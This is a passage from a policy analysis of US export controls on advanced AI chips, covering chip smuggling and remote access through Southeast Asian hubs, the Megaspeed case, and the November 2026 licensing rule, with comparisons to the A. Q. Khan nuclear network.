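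The rules for China itself had meanwhile loosened. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in the Federal Register, changed how officials judged applications to export certain chips. It capped shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States, and required the recipient to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

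### The AI Diffusion Rule and its small orders

The Biden administration tried to replace the borrowed country groups a week before it left office. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a new rule that would let 18 close allies buy chips without restriction. *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, lists Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan among them. Countries of concern remained barred, and most other countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE, fell between the two groups.

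Buyers in each middle-tier country could together import no more than the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips. A government could raise this cap to 100,000 by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, clean energy and technology security. A company that met American security standards could apply for a separate allowance of up to 320,000 chips over two years.

Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the national cap. The White House said the overwhelming majority of orders were this small, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations. Exempting them would have saved licensing officers much work on harmless sales.

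Companies could also have abused the allowance. Thirty of them ordering 1,700 chips each could have brought 51,000 into a country, more than the whole cap, without applying for a licence. Khan's associates in Dubai used several trading companies at once, and registering another company costs little. Sending the chips on to China would still have been illegal, but no official would have examined the orders beforehand.

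*Covert Compute*, a report for the Washington research organisation C4ADS (Kondi 2026), found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Fifty-six chips are far too few to train a leading AI model, but they may be enough for a military research project.

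Critics of the rule worried more about how the middle countries would react. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that the caps would hurt economies like Malaysia's, which was on course to have the world's third-largest data centre industry by 2026. It also warned that the caps would push such countries towards openly available AI models, with China as the leading supplier.

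No one ever had to comply with the caps. The Bureau of Industry and Security had given exporters 120 days to prepare, until 15 May 2025. On 13 May, under the Trump administration, it announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. It also promised a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

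Dropping the Diffusion Rule also caused confusion about the older control on Chinese-owned buyers, because the rule had moved part of that control to another section of the regulations. Mondaq's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* explains that exporters were unsure whether the control still applied until the bureau confirmed in 2026 that it did. This affected sales to buyers such as a company in Malaysia with a parent in China.

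### Re-export and remote access

A Chinese company can get access to restricted chips through a third country in two main ways. It can have somebody buy them there and ship them to China, or it can use chips in a data centre there over the internet. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that the two routes together probably supply almost half of China's AI computing power.

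The first route closely resembles what Khan's network did. In most of the alleged cases, Grunewald writes, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had a clear use for. The largest case involves servers made by the American company Supermicro, and US prosecutors charged one of its founders in March 2026. A Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of the servers. Running them would have required more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts in total. A licensing official could have asked where the company planned to run the servers. But the 2023 rule required no licence for Thailand, so it was mainly up to the seller to ask.

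The second route is often lawful. Grunewald notes that a Chinese customer can generally rent restricted chips abroad as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Such a rental is not diversion if the owner declared it honestly, because the chips stay with the declared end user. Customs officers have nothing to inspect because only data crosses the border.

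In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models home, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story cited by Fortune (2025). Fortune reported that June that Malaysia's trade ministry was checking whether anyone had broken a Malaysian law. The ministry later found no evidence of illicit trade in advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The *Journal*'s story and the ministry's finding could both be accurate, since the engineers would not have needed to trade any chips.

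Remote access to AI chips may be as large as smuggling. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) cites industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity, or 700 megawatts, serves the Chinese market. If $2.5 billion worth of AI servers needs about 100 megawatts, that capacity could support about $17 billion worth. Much of it must be used for ordinary computers, but even a fifth of the 700 megawatts could support about $3.5 billion worth of AI servers.

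### The Singapore prosecutions

In February 2025 Singapore charged three people with lying about the destination of Nvidia servers worth millions of dollars. The authorities warned that they would not let businesses exploit Singapore's name to evade other countries' rules, according to Fudzilla, a technology news site. By June 2026 prosecutors had charged a fourth executive in their Nvidia investigation, The Straits Times reported.

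The chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, is accused in Singapore of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists the allegations against the company and puts the quantity at about 10,000 H100s worth $250 million. Analysts commonly use the H100, an Nvidia chip, as a unit of computing power.

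Singapore's February charges concerned false statements, so it could bring them without enforcing American export law. This is useful for a hub whose own control list differs from the United States'. Dubai might have brought similar charges over the false labels on Khan's centrifuge parts. But such charges require that somebody lied. A buyer that never says where the servers will end up has made no false statement, and a seller eager for the order may not ask.

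### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is the largest known Southeast Asian importer of Nvidia hardware, according to press reports that Kondi cites. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It put servers in data centres in the region and rented them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba.

American officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips went to China. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. By Grunewald's account, Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. For comparison, Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips had legally entered mainland China since Washington allowed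 those sales in December 2025.

Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. Nvidia later said it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many it found there. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, said Nvidia had "counted every one". If that is right, poor record-keeping explains the 50,000 missing chips. It would still be odd for a company that rents out expensive chips to leave so many in warehouses.

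Megaspeed's ownership is also in dispute. Kondi writes that its ultimate owners may have ties to China, and Alibaba reportedly lent the company money with its Malaysian business as collateral. A company with a parent in China would have needed American licences for its purchases, so the licence-free status of Singapore and Malaysia depended on somebody knowing who really owned the buyer. Khan's associates had shown how easily a trading company could obscure that.

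The governments' positions in November 2026 were as follows.

| Government | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Suspects that some chips reached China. The Justice Department has taken over the investigation from the Commerce Department |
| Singapore | Investigated Megaspeed and other companies in 2025, and says it "received limited information or assistance" from American counterparts |
| Malaysia | Has received no formal request from either country and has seen no sign that Megaspeed moved chips out, but has not cleared the company |

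Malaysia's position changed during November. On 10 November its trade minister said Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence" against it and no foreign request. Three days later, Teoh reports, the ministry said its visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant were routine monitoring and did not clear anyone. On 19 November the deputy minister told parliament that Malaysia would review, under its own law, whether anyone had re-exported imported chips (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

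Singapore's complaint recalls the Khan prosecutions, in which German prosecutors received only partial help, or none, from Washington. Until governments share what they know, each can truthfully say it has too little evidence to act. The best evidence so far, the count of Megaspeed's chips, came from Nvidia, which had sold the company chips and had an obvious interest in finding them all.

### Malaysia's permit rule of July 2025

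The United States began pressing Malaysia over chip shipments well before the Megaspeed affair became a public scandal. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. Zafrul Aziz, then trade minister, said Washington wanted to make sure that servers reached their declared destination and did not "suddenly move to another ship". He formed a task force with the digital minister to tighten the rules.

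In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit for advanced AI chips of American origin leaving the country. The rule covers export, transit and transshipment, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The government could act quickly because the Strategic Trade Act of 2010 already gave it power over all three. Malaysia had taken six years to pass that law after Resolution 1540.

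Malaysia still requires no licence to import the chips, so officials have no list of licensed imports to compare with export permits. If a company imports 1,000 chips and later has only 600, the permit system will not reveal the difference unless the other 400 turn up at a port. An import licence would at least create a record of who took delivery, which an inspector could check.

Data centres also have no duty to name their end users, so the permit rule does nothing about remote access, and the Malaysian government cannot readily identify the Chinese companies that use chips on its territory. Nvidia fills part of this gap with contracts that require its cloud partners to supply some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services. Those terms bind only Nvidia's partners, and Nvidia loses sales if it enforces them strictly.

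The government has strong economic reasons to control chips only when they leave the country. Data centres accounted for RM95.8 billion of approved investment in the first half of 2026, or 43.9 per cent of the total, compared with RM1.25 billion in 2021. An import licence would delay every project, whereas an exit permit would not affect a data centre that keeps its chips in the country. But sending chips out before July 2025 would not have breached the permit rule, which did not yet exist, and most of Megaspeed's reported purchases came before or around that date.

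### Two seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

In 2026 Malaysian customs announced two seizures of AI servers in the free zone at Kuala Lumpur International Airport. The Straits Times reported the first. Fortune reported the second, and AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) gives a more exact value for it.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
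| Inspection | 5 June | 15 October |
| Announcement | 26 June | 28 October |
| Servers | 72 | 30 |
| Value | RM52.9 million | About RM49.5 million |
| Value per server | RM735,000 | RM1.65 million |
| Declared as | "Computer components" | "Electric components" |

The October servers were worth more than twice as much each, probably because they held newer or more powerful chips. Both shipments had arrived by air and were bound for another Asian country, which customs did not name. A Malaysian company had arranged each shipment, and officers called it in for questioning. Customs believes a single syndicate was behind five smuggling attempts, including these two.

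Customs said the syndicate had listed Malaysia as a transit point to avoid restrictions. This would have made sense in most countries before 2004, when officers had little power over cargo that was only passing through, but the 2025 rule also covers transit. The smugglers may not have known that, or they may have expected that nobody would inspect the shipment.

The seizures are the clearest sign in this history that a hub's law can stop smuggling. Malaysian police had to conclude in 2004 that SCOPE's exports were legal, but customs officers could now confiscate servers that a smuggler had flown in and meant to fly straight out. Their job was easier, though, because a rack of AI servers is much simpler to recognise than a centrifuge casing.

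They also stopped only small quantities. If each server held eight chips, as many AI servers do, the June cargo contained 576 chips and the October cargo 240. Either would have fitted easily within the Diffusion Rule's allowance for a small order.

Some servers apparently got through after the rule took effect. On 30 November 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said that it had traced servers reportedly found in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer, according to The Star's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Gigabyte had shipped the servers in late 2025 and traced them by matching serial numbers, evidence that was rarely available for centrifuge parts. If the servers physically went through Malaysia, somebody must have taken them out without a permit or obtained one on false grounds.

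### $3.2 billion or $13.4 million

Two studies of the trade through Malaysia and its neighbours reach very different figures. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI) compares Chinese and Malaysian customs statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The remaining $3.2 billion appears only in China's statistics.

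The method assumes that exporters in Malaysia have much more reason to hide restricted chips from officials than importers in China do, because selling such chips in China is not illegal, as Epoch AI notes. If exporters hide the chips and importers declare them, smuggled servers will appear in Chinese import figures but not in Malaysian export figures.

Kondi instead looked for individual shipments. Using trade records from Southeast Asia, C4ADS identified 50 exports of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 a shipment, which is less than the value of one of the servers seized in October.

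The first figure is about 240 times the second, although C4ADS covered three countries and an extra year. The gap is mainly because C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents. Both airport cargoes carried false descriptions, so this method would have missed them. The June seizure alone was worth about as much as all 50 shipments combined. Kondi says the findings "almost certainly understate" the real volume, and the seizures support that.

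The larger figure could be wrong in the opposite direction, because it includes every server that the two countries recorded differently, whatever was inside. Several ordinary causes could contribute to the gap:

- **Sales through Hong Kong or Singapore.** Customs statistics usually credit an import to the country that made the goods, but an export to its last known destination. A server assembled in Malaysia and sold to China through Hong Kong would then be a Malaysian import in China's figures and an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's.
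- **Free zones.** Some countries leave goods that only pass through a free zone out of their export figures, even when the trade is legal.
- **Product codes.** The international heading for computers covers cheap notebooks as well as AI servers, as Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* points out about Taiwanese data. If Malaysian and Chinese officers used different subheadings for the same machine, it would look as if an export were missing.
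- **Freight and insurance.** Import values usually include them and export values don't. This might add a tenth, which would raise $0.6 billion to about $0.66 billion, so it explains very little.

Legal chips might also explain the gap. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the earlier controls, and China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted the chip in April 2025. If less than a fifth of those had arrived in servers from Malaysia, they would equal the whole gap. Malaysia should have recorded them as exports to China, unless they travelled through Hong Kong.

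The gap is good evidence that far more servers went from Malaysia to China than Malaysia recorded as exports to China, but weaker evidence that those servers held restricted chips. Monthly figures could help show whether servers with H20 chips explain the gap. If it stayed as wide after April 2025, when legal H20 sales stopped, those servers could not be the main cause. A large surplus in Malaysia's recorded exports to Hong Kong and Singapore would suggest that many of the missing servers had reached China through those places.

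Neither study gives a reliable total for Malaysia. The $13.4 million of smuggling that C4ADS found is at most 1/240 of the gap. Given the seizures and the Gigabyte servers, it is much harder to believe that the rest of the gap has an innocent explanation than that all of it is smuggling, so the true value of the smuggling is probably well above $13.4 million. How far above depends mostly on the trade through Hong Kong.

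### Estimates for all routes

Epoch AI has also estimated chip smuggling into China from all countries. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, about a third of China's computing power, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The estimate excludes remote access to chips abroad.

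The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts from indictments and press reports of diverted chips, reduces the total for allegations that may be false, and raises it for undetected cases. This gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in the Chinese market by the amount each is likely to sell, which gives 700,000. The two results are fairly close, which is encouraging, although both draw on some of the same chips and news reports.

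The estimated total depends most on the detection rate. Epoch AI puts this rate at 10 to 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Known allegations cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. If all of them were true, a detection rate of 80 per cent would imply a total of 375,000, and 10 per cent would imply 3 million.

Two disputed or untried cases account for nearly 90 per cent of the computing power in those allegations: Supermicro, with about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed, with 111,000. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing. Removing Megaspeed would cut the total in the known allegations by about two-fifths.

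At roughly $18,000 per H100-equivalent, the price implied by the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion trade gap would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all routes. That is not implausibly large for a country with Malaysia's share of the region's data centres, though part of the gap may have other causes.

Both of the largest alleged diversions went through countries where the 2023 rule required no licence for most buyers, Thailand in one case and Malaysia and Singapore in the other. Neither case features the UAE, where exports did need a licence. This fits the view that licensing deterred smugglers, but fewer chips may have reached the UAE to begin with, or investigators may have concentrated on Southeast Asia. Smugglers may also have used a country with favoured status. In June 2026 The Straits Times carried a report that Taiwan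 suspected smugglers of moving Nvidia chips to China through Japan, one of the 18 allies that the Diffusion Rule would have exempted completely.

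## The US rule of November 2026 and which states a chip control should cover

Since 19 November 2026, most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil have needed an American licence to import advanced AI chips. The rule that imposed this requirement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also restricts what Chinese companies can do with chips in data centres outside China. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

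The text mostly says "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier rules said "AI". A footnote attributes the change to Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*.

### Destinations and data centres

One part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any of the five countries, or to transfer them to another company inside one. No licence is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The bureau describes the risk of diversion in the five countries as "higher-than-normal" in one passage and "unacceptable" in another, which are different standards.

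The rule's other main part applies in every country and depends on who uses the chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Officials will decide applications case by case.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The table applies the rule to hypothetical cases.

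| Case | Licence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian company imports 100 H100s for its own research | Yes | Malaysia is a listed destination |
| An American cloud company imports 5,000 for its Malaysian data centre and has no Chinese customers | No | The company is American, but the exporter must report the sale |
| The same company later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer | Yes | The change of use takes it over the threshold |
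| A Japanese data centre imports 1,000 to rent to a Chinese AI developer | Yes | The data-centre control applies everywhere |
| A Japanese data centre imports 500 to rent to a Chinese AI developer | No | 500 is below the threshold, if the centre is not linked to others |

A Chinese developer could try to stay below the threshold by renting 500 chips from each of ten operators. The rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, so this would succeed only if the centres were not networked that way. Separate centres are much less useful for training a large model, but they would be adequate for running many copies of a finished one.

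Like a catch-all control, the data-centre control depends on what the exporter knows. SCOPE, the Malaysian company that made centrifuge parts, never asked its customers about end use, so it could say it did not know. A chip exporter would find it harder to say this, because the rule requires exporters and data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers. The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products on a shopping site or videos on a social network.

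The data-centre control reverses an earlier American position. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau decided in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. Data centres in Malaysia could therefore rent restricted chips to Chinese customers without breaking American law. Those already doing so above the threshold now have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of past rentals "contestable", and the 2009 and 2014 opinions give operators a good reason to challenge them.

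In the rule, the Commerce Department also warns governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and may respond by restricting imports, adding licence requirements, lowering a country's status in the export control system or blacklisting companies. American pressure probably did more than Resolution 1540 to bring about Malaysia's law of 2010, and this rule puts such pressure in writing. But "tolerate" could describe either a government that protects smugglers or one with too few customs officers to find them.

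According to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The bureau's staff will still have to process the applications.

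### Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil respond

In a statement on 16 November, Singapore's government said that the country did not condone companies using their association with it to circumvent other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The next day Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce foreign export controls but can help American officials carry out checks. It had helped them inspect goods and documents at Megaspeed in June 2025 (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Singapore's own inquiry into possible false declarations ended for one former Megaspeed executive with a stern warning for giving police inaccurate information and a ban on returning.

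Tham also reports that Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's chip revenue in 2025 but used only 1 per cent of the chips. Most chips sold to buyers in Singapore never enter the country. The new licence requirement may affect far less than that 22 per cent, because a chip billed to Singapore and delivered to Australia is not an export to Singapore. The Malaysian company that became SCOPE likewise bought aluminium in 2001 and had it delivered to Switzerland.

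Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres on 18 November to comply with the rule (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He was also asking Washington what the rule meant for data centres that serve third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). The question is important because about half of Malaysia's data centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

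On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the rule without knowing who had imported the chips. "So, we proposed (to the US): give us a list," he said, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia could have kept such a list if it had required import licences. The US government may not have a complete list either, because until November most sales to Malaysia needed no American licence. Nvidia and the server makers do have sales records. Licence applications and exporters' reports should now identify new buyers, but not those who bought chips before the rule.

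By then the United States had blacklisted Megaspeed and six affiliated companies, and Malaysia told the operators of its 117 approved data centre projects not to do business with those companies.

According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted a condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. He would not accept one that stopped Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. Neither condition concerns licences to import AI chips, and Anwar may have been describing a separate trade agreement. Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) reported that on 6 December he called the US chip export restrictions quite worrying, said the situation was under control, and told two ministers to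 study the effects.

The costs began before the rule was published. Bankers told Teoh in mid-November that lenders had halted about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres and expected delays of up to six months. The power company YTL, whose parent group is one of Nvidia's cloud partners, had lost an eighth of its market value in a week. Investors were also reacting to the Megaspeed scandal, so the expected controls did not cause all of this.

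Brazil's inclusion is the hardest to explain, and it is the only Latin American country on the list. *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (The Brazilian Report, 2026) criticises the rule for giving no reason and suggests that the cause may be a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok has planned a data centre. If so, the list is poorly targeted. TikTok's parent company is Chinese, so its subsidiaries already needed a licence to buy chips, and the exception for recommender systems could cover much of what TikTok does in a rented data centre. Meanwhile, the Brazilian government may need American permission for a planned federal supercomputer, according to *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (Queiroz, 2026), which stresses that the rule is not an embargo.

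The Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations account for Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore. They may also account for Indonesia, since one blacklisted company is PT Megaspeed International, and "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company.

### How far chips resemble centrifuge parts

The methods of diversion have changed little. Smugglers in both periods used false labels and little-known trading firms, and worked in busy commercial centres where another shipment attracted no attention.

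The goods themselves are very different, and so is the law that applies to them.

| | Centrifuge parts, to 2003 | AI chips, 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could make them | Many engineering workshops | A few companies, mostly to Nvidia's designs |
| Recognising them | Malaysian nuclear specialists could not identify parts from photographs | Customs officers can recognise a server, and makers can trace serial numbers |
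| Law after the first sale | Mainly the hub's own law | US law also applies to each re-export |
| Work done in the hub | Buying, repacking, shipping and some manufacture | Buying, shipping and running data centres |
| Lawful local use | Almost none | Large and growing |
| Use without shipment | Impossible | Possible through remote access |

Because few companies make AI chips, the United States has a power over them that no government had over Khan's suppliers. If Germany had stopped every German company from selling to the network, Tahir could have looked for a workshop in Turkey or Malaysia. If Nvidia and its server makers refuse to supply a smuggler, he has to find another buyer to order for him, because a workshop like the one in Shah Alam cannot make an H100.

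This power is smaller than it looks. Chips are easier to recognise than centrifuge parts, but their misuse is harder to recognise because they have so many lawful uses. A centrifuge casing in Dubai had no innocent explanation once somebody had identified it. A rack of AI servers in a Malaysian data centre is ordinary, and an inspector who finds one still has to discover who owns it, who rents it and whether it will be there next month.

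Remote access to chips has no counterpart in the Khan case, because nobody in Libya could have enriched uranium remotely in Malaysia. The nearest equivalent would have been a plant in Malaysia that enriched uranium for Libya, which the Malaysian government could not have overlooked for long. A data centre, however, can serve a foreign customer for years without the host government learning the customer's name. The Khan case therefore offers little guidance on remote access, but a good deal on trading companies and ports.

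### What "no controlled industry" would mean

An exemption for states without a controlled industry was fairly easy to define for uranium enrichment, because a state either had an enrichment plant or did not. It is much harder to define for AI chips.

If the industry means factories that make advanced AI chips, all five listed states would be exempt, because none has such a factory. But Malaysia and Singapore have large businesses that package chips, which means mounting them in protective cases, connecting them and testing them. The November rule regulates such companies. A packager that handles certain advanced chips for a designer that lacks American approval must presume that they are restricted data-centre chips, and has fewer ways to show otherwise. An exemption that ignored packaging would cover companies that the United States already considers important enough to regulate.

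Data centres are a stronger reason to include Malaysia, but it is unclear how much computing power should count. The rule's threshold of about 760 H100s equals 95 servers of eight chips each. Malaysian customs seized 102 servers in its two airport cases of 2026, so a country could meet this definition of a controlled industry with one or two deliveries. The government failed to notice even SCOPE's factory, which took more than a year to set up.

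A higher threshold would exempt more countries but would need frequent checking. The exempting government would also have to count chips in a country where the exemption meant nobody had to report them.

### Full exemption for states without the industry

The rules before 2004 effectively took this approach to nuclear goods, and American policy came close to it for chips in Malaysia and Singapore until November 2026. The best argument for it is that small states have more urgent needs, as O'Neil Hamilton noted in discussing Resolution 1540. A country that imports a few AI servers for its university would gain very little from a licensing office.

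An exempt state bears no burden from the controls until its exemption ends. When Malaysia's ended, its data centre industry faced the prospect of new controls all at once, and banks stopped lending while they waited for the details. Phasing in the controls might have done less harm in the end, but Malaysia attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment while it was exempt and might reasonably prefer that outcome.

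If an exemption fails, the likely reason is that a trading company registered in the exempt state to avoid the control. The supplier country could end the exemption at the first sign of trouble, but the United States ended its exemption only after Megaspeed had reportedly bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

### A few light duties for every state

Resolution 1540 is the obvious model, and Blackford's proposal for a universal list of nuclear equipment came from the same idea. For chips, states could be required to record who imports them, punish false customs declarations, allow officers to open cargo in transit, and answer questions from other governments. A country that imported ten servers a year would have to keep only ten entries for that year. Malaysia would already have had the list that Johari had to request from Washington.

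This design would probably fail first because states would be slow to pass the laws it requires. Many were slow to carry out Resolution 1540, and there is no reason to expect them to act faster on American chips. A register of imports would also not show who was using the chips remotely, unless large data centres had to name their main customers. But even a poorly enforced law would help after a tip-off, because prosecutors could bring charges under it.

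It is also unclear who could impose such duties. The Security Council bound every state in 2004 because all its members agreed that terrorists and smugglers should not obtain weapons of mass destruction. China has a veto there and is very unlikely to vote for controls meant to keep chips from Chinese companies. The duties would have to come from agreements with the United States or from conditions on its sales, and many states would object to them as they once objected to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists.

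### A list of risky destinations

The United States has chosen this design, alongside its worldwide control on data centres. It places no obligations on most small states and lets licensing officers concentrate on the countries where they expect diversion. Within the listed countries, however, honest buyers bear most of the burden. A Malaysian cloud company now has to wait for a licence, while an American competitor operating in Malaysia does not. Exempting American companies is sensible if they are less likely to divert chips, but the charges against a founder of Supermicro, an American company, are a reason for caution.

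Governments also tend to be late in adding countries to a list. The United States was asking Malaysia to monitor Nvidia shipments by March 2025 and added it to the list 20 months later. In the Khan network, SCOPE sent its last known shipment of centrifuge parts 20 months after taking that name. Smugglers can operate in a country until it is listed and then move to one that is not.

The bureau responds that it can add countries quickly and punish those that tolerate evasion. This may discourage some governments from welcoming the trade, but it would do less to stop a company that needs an address in a new country for only a few months.

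### Control by suppliers alone

Some people would leave hub governments out and rely on Nvidia, the server makers and American licensing officers. Singapore takes a position close to this, because it will help with American checks but will not enforce American export controls. Nvidia's contracts with its cloud partners already set some limits on the partners' Chinese business.

Small states would need no new law or staff under this design, but a hospital or university might wait months for a decision in Washington that its own government could not influence.

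The case for supplier control is stronger for chips than it was for centrifuge parts, because chips have so few suppliers. Serial numbers helped Gigabyte trace its servers, but only after the servers had apparently left Malaysia. Suppliers also have a commercial reason to accept a customer's explanation, and a false end-user statement can deceive an honest supplier.

Checks on delivered goods can reduce both problems, but American officials need the host government's permission to make them. If they find servers missing, they need local police to question the people who moved them. Supplier control therefore works best in a country with at least some law of its own.

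### Nine cases and three criteria

The following test is the author's own and does not come from any of the sources. It takes nine cases of hubs or suspected hubs and asks whether each would have been exempt under three simple criteria:

- **No controlled industry.** The state has no enrichment plant or, for the 2026 cases, no factory making advanced AI chips.
- **Membership of a suppliers' group.** The relevant group is the Nuclear Suppliers Group for the earlier cases. For chips it is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods, including electronics.
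- **Modest trade.** The state's imports and exports of goods, added together, are worth less than its gross domestic product. This is a rough way of leaving out trading centres.

| Case | No controlled industry | Membership | Modest trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubai, 1994 | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Malaysia, 2001 | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Turkey, about 2000 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
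| South Africa, about 2000 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Indonesia, 2026 | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| Malaysia, 2026 | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Singapore, 2026 | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Thailand, 2026 | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Brazil, 2026 | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| **Hubs exempted** | **9 of 9** | **2 of 9** | **4 of 9** |

Exempting states that lack a controlled industry would have exempted every case. If the definition of that industry also includes packaging and large data centres, at least Malaysia and Singapore are not exempt in 2026, which leaves seven or fewer of the cases exempt. An equally broad definition for nuclear goods would have to include ordinary machine shops, and then hardly any country would be exempt.

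Exempting states by membership produces the fewest errors, but those errors are serious, because firms in South Africa and Turkey did some of the most important work on the Libyan order. This criterion would also exempt Japan, another suspected route for smuggled chips.

The trade criterion's results depend on awkward choices. The table uses Dubai's own trade figures, and the UAE as a whole might have been exempt because its oil industry made its economy much larger. Malaysia is covered in 2001 because it traded a great deal, which has little to do with why Tahir had a factory built there. Exempting Brazil and Indonesia may not be an error, since neither country's role in diversion is well established. Without those two, the criterion exempts two of seven hubs, Turkey and South Africa, which membership also exempts.

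The table counts only the hubs and suspected hubs that each criterion would exempt, so a criterion that exempted nobody would score a perfect zero. Because the sample contains no other states, it cannot show how many harmless states each criterion would burden. The membership criterion, for example, would cover 151 of the 193 UN members, most of which have probably never been a hub for either trade. The author also chose the criteria knowing how the older cases turned out. A fairer test would fix the criteria first, apply them to every state in a given year, and then see which states became hubs over the next ten years.
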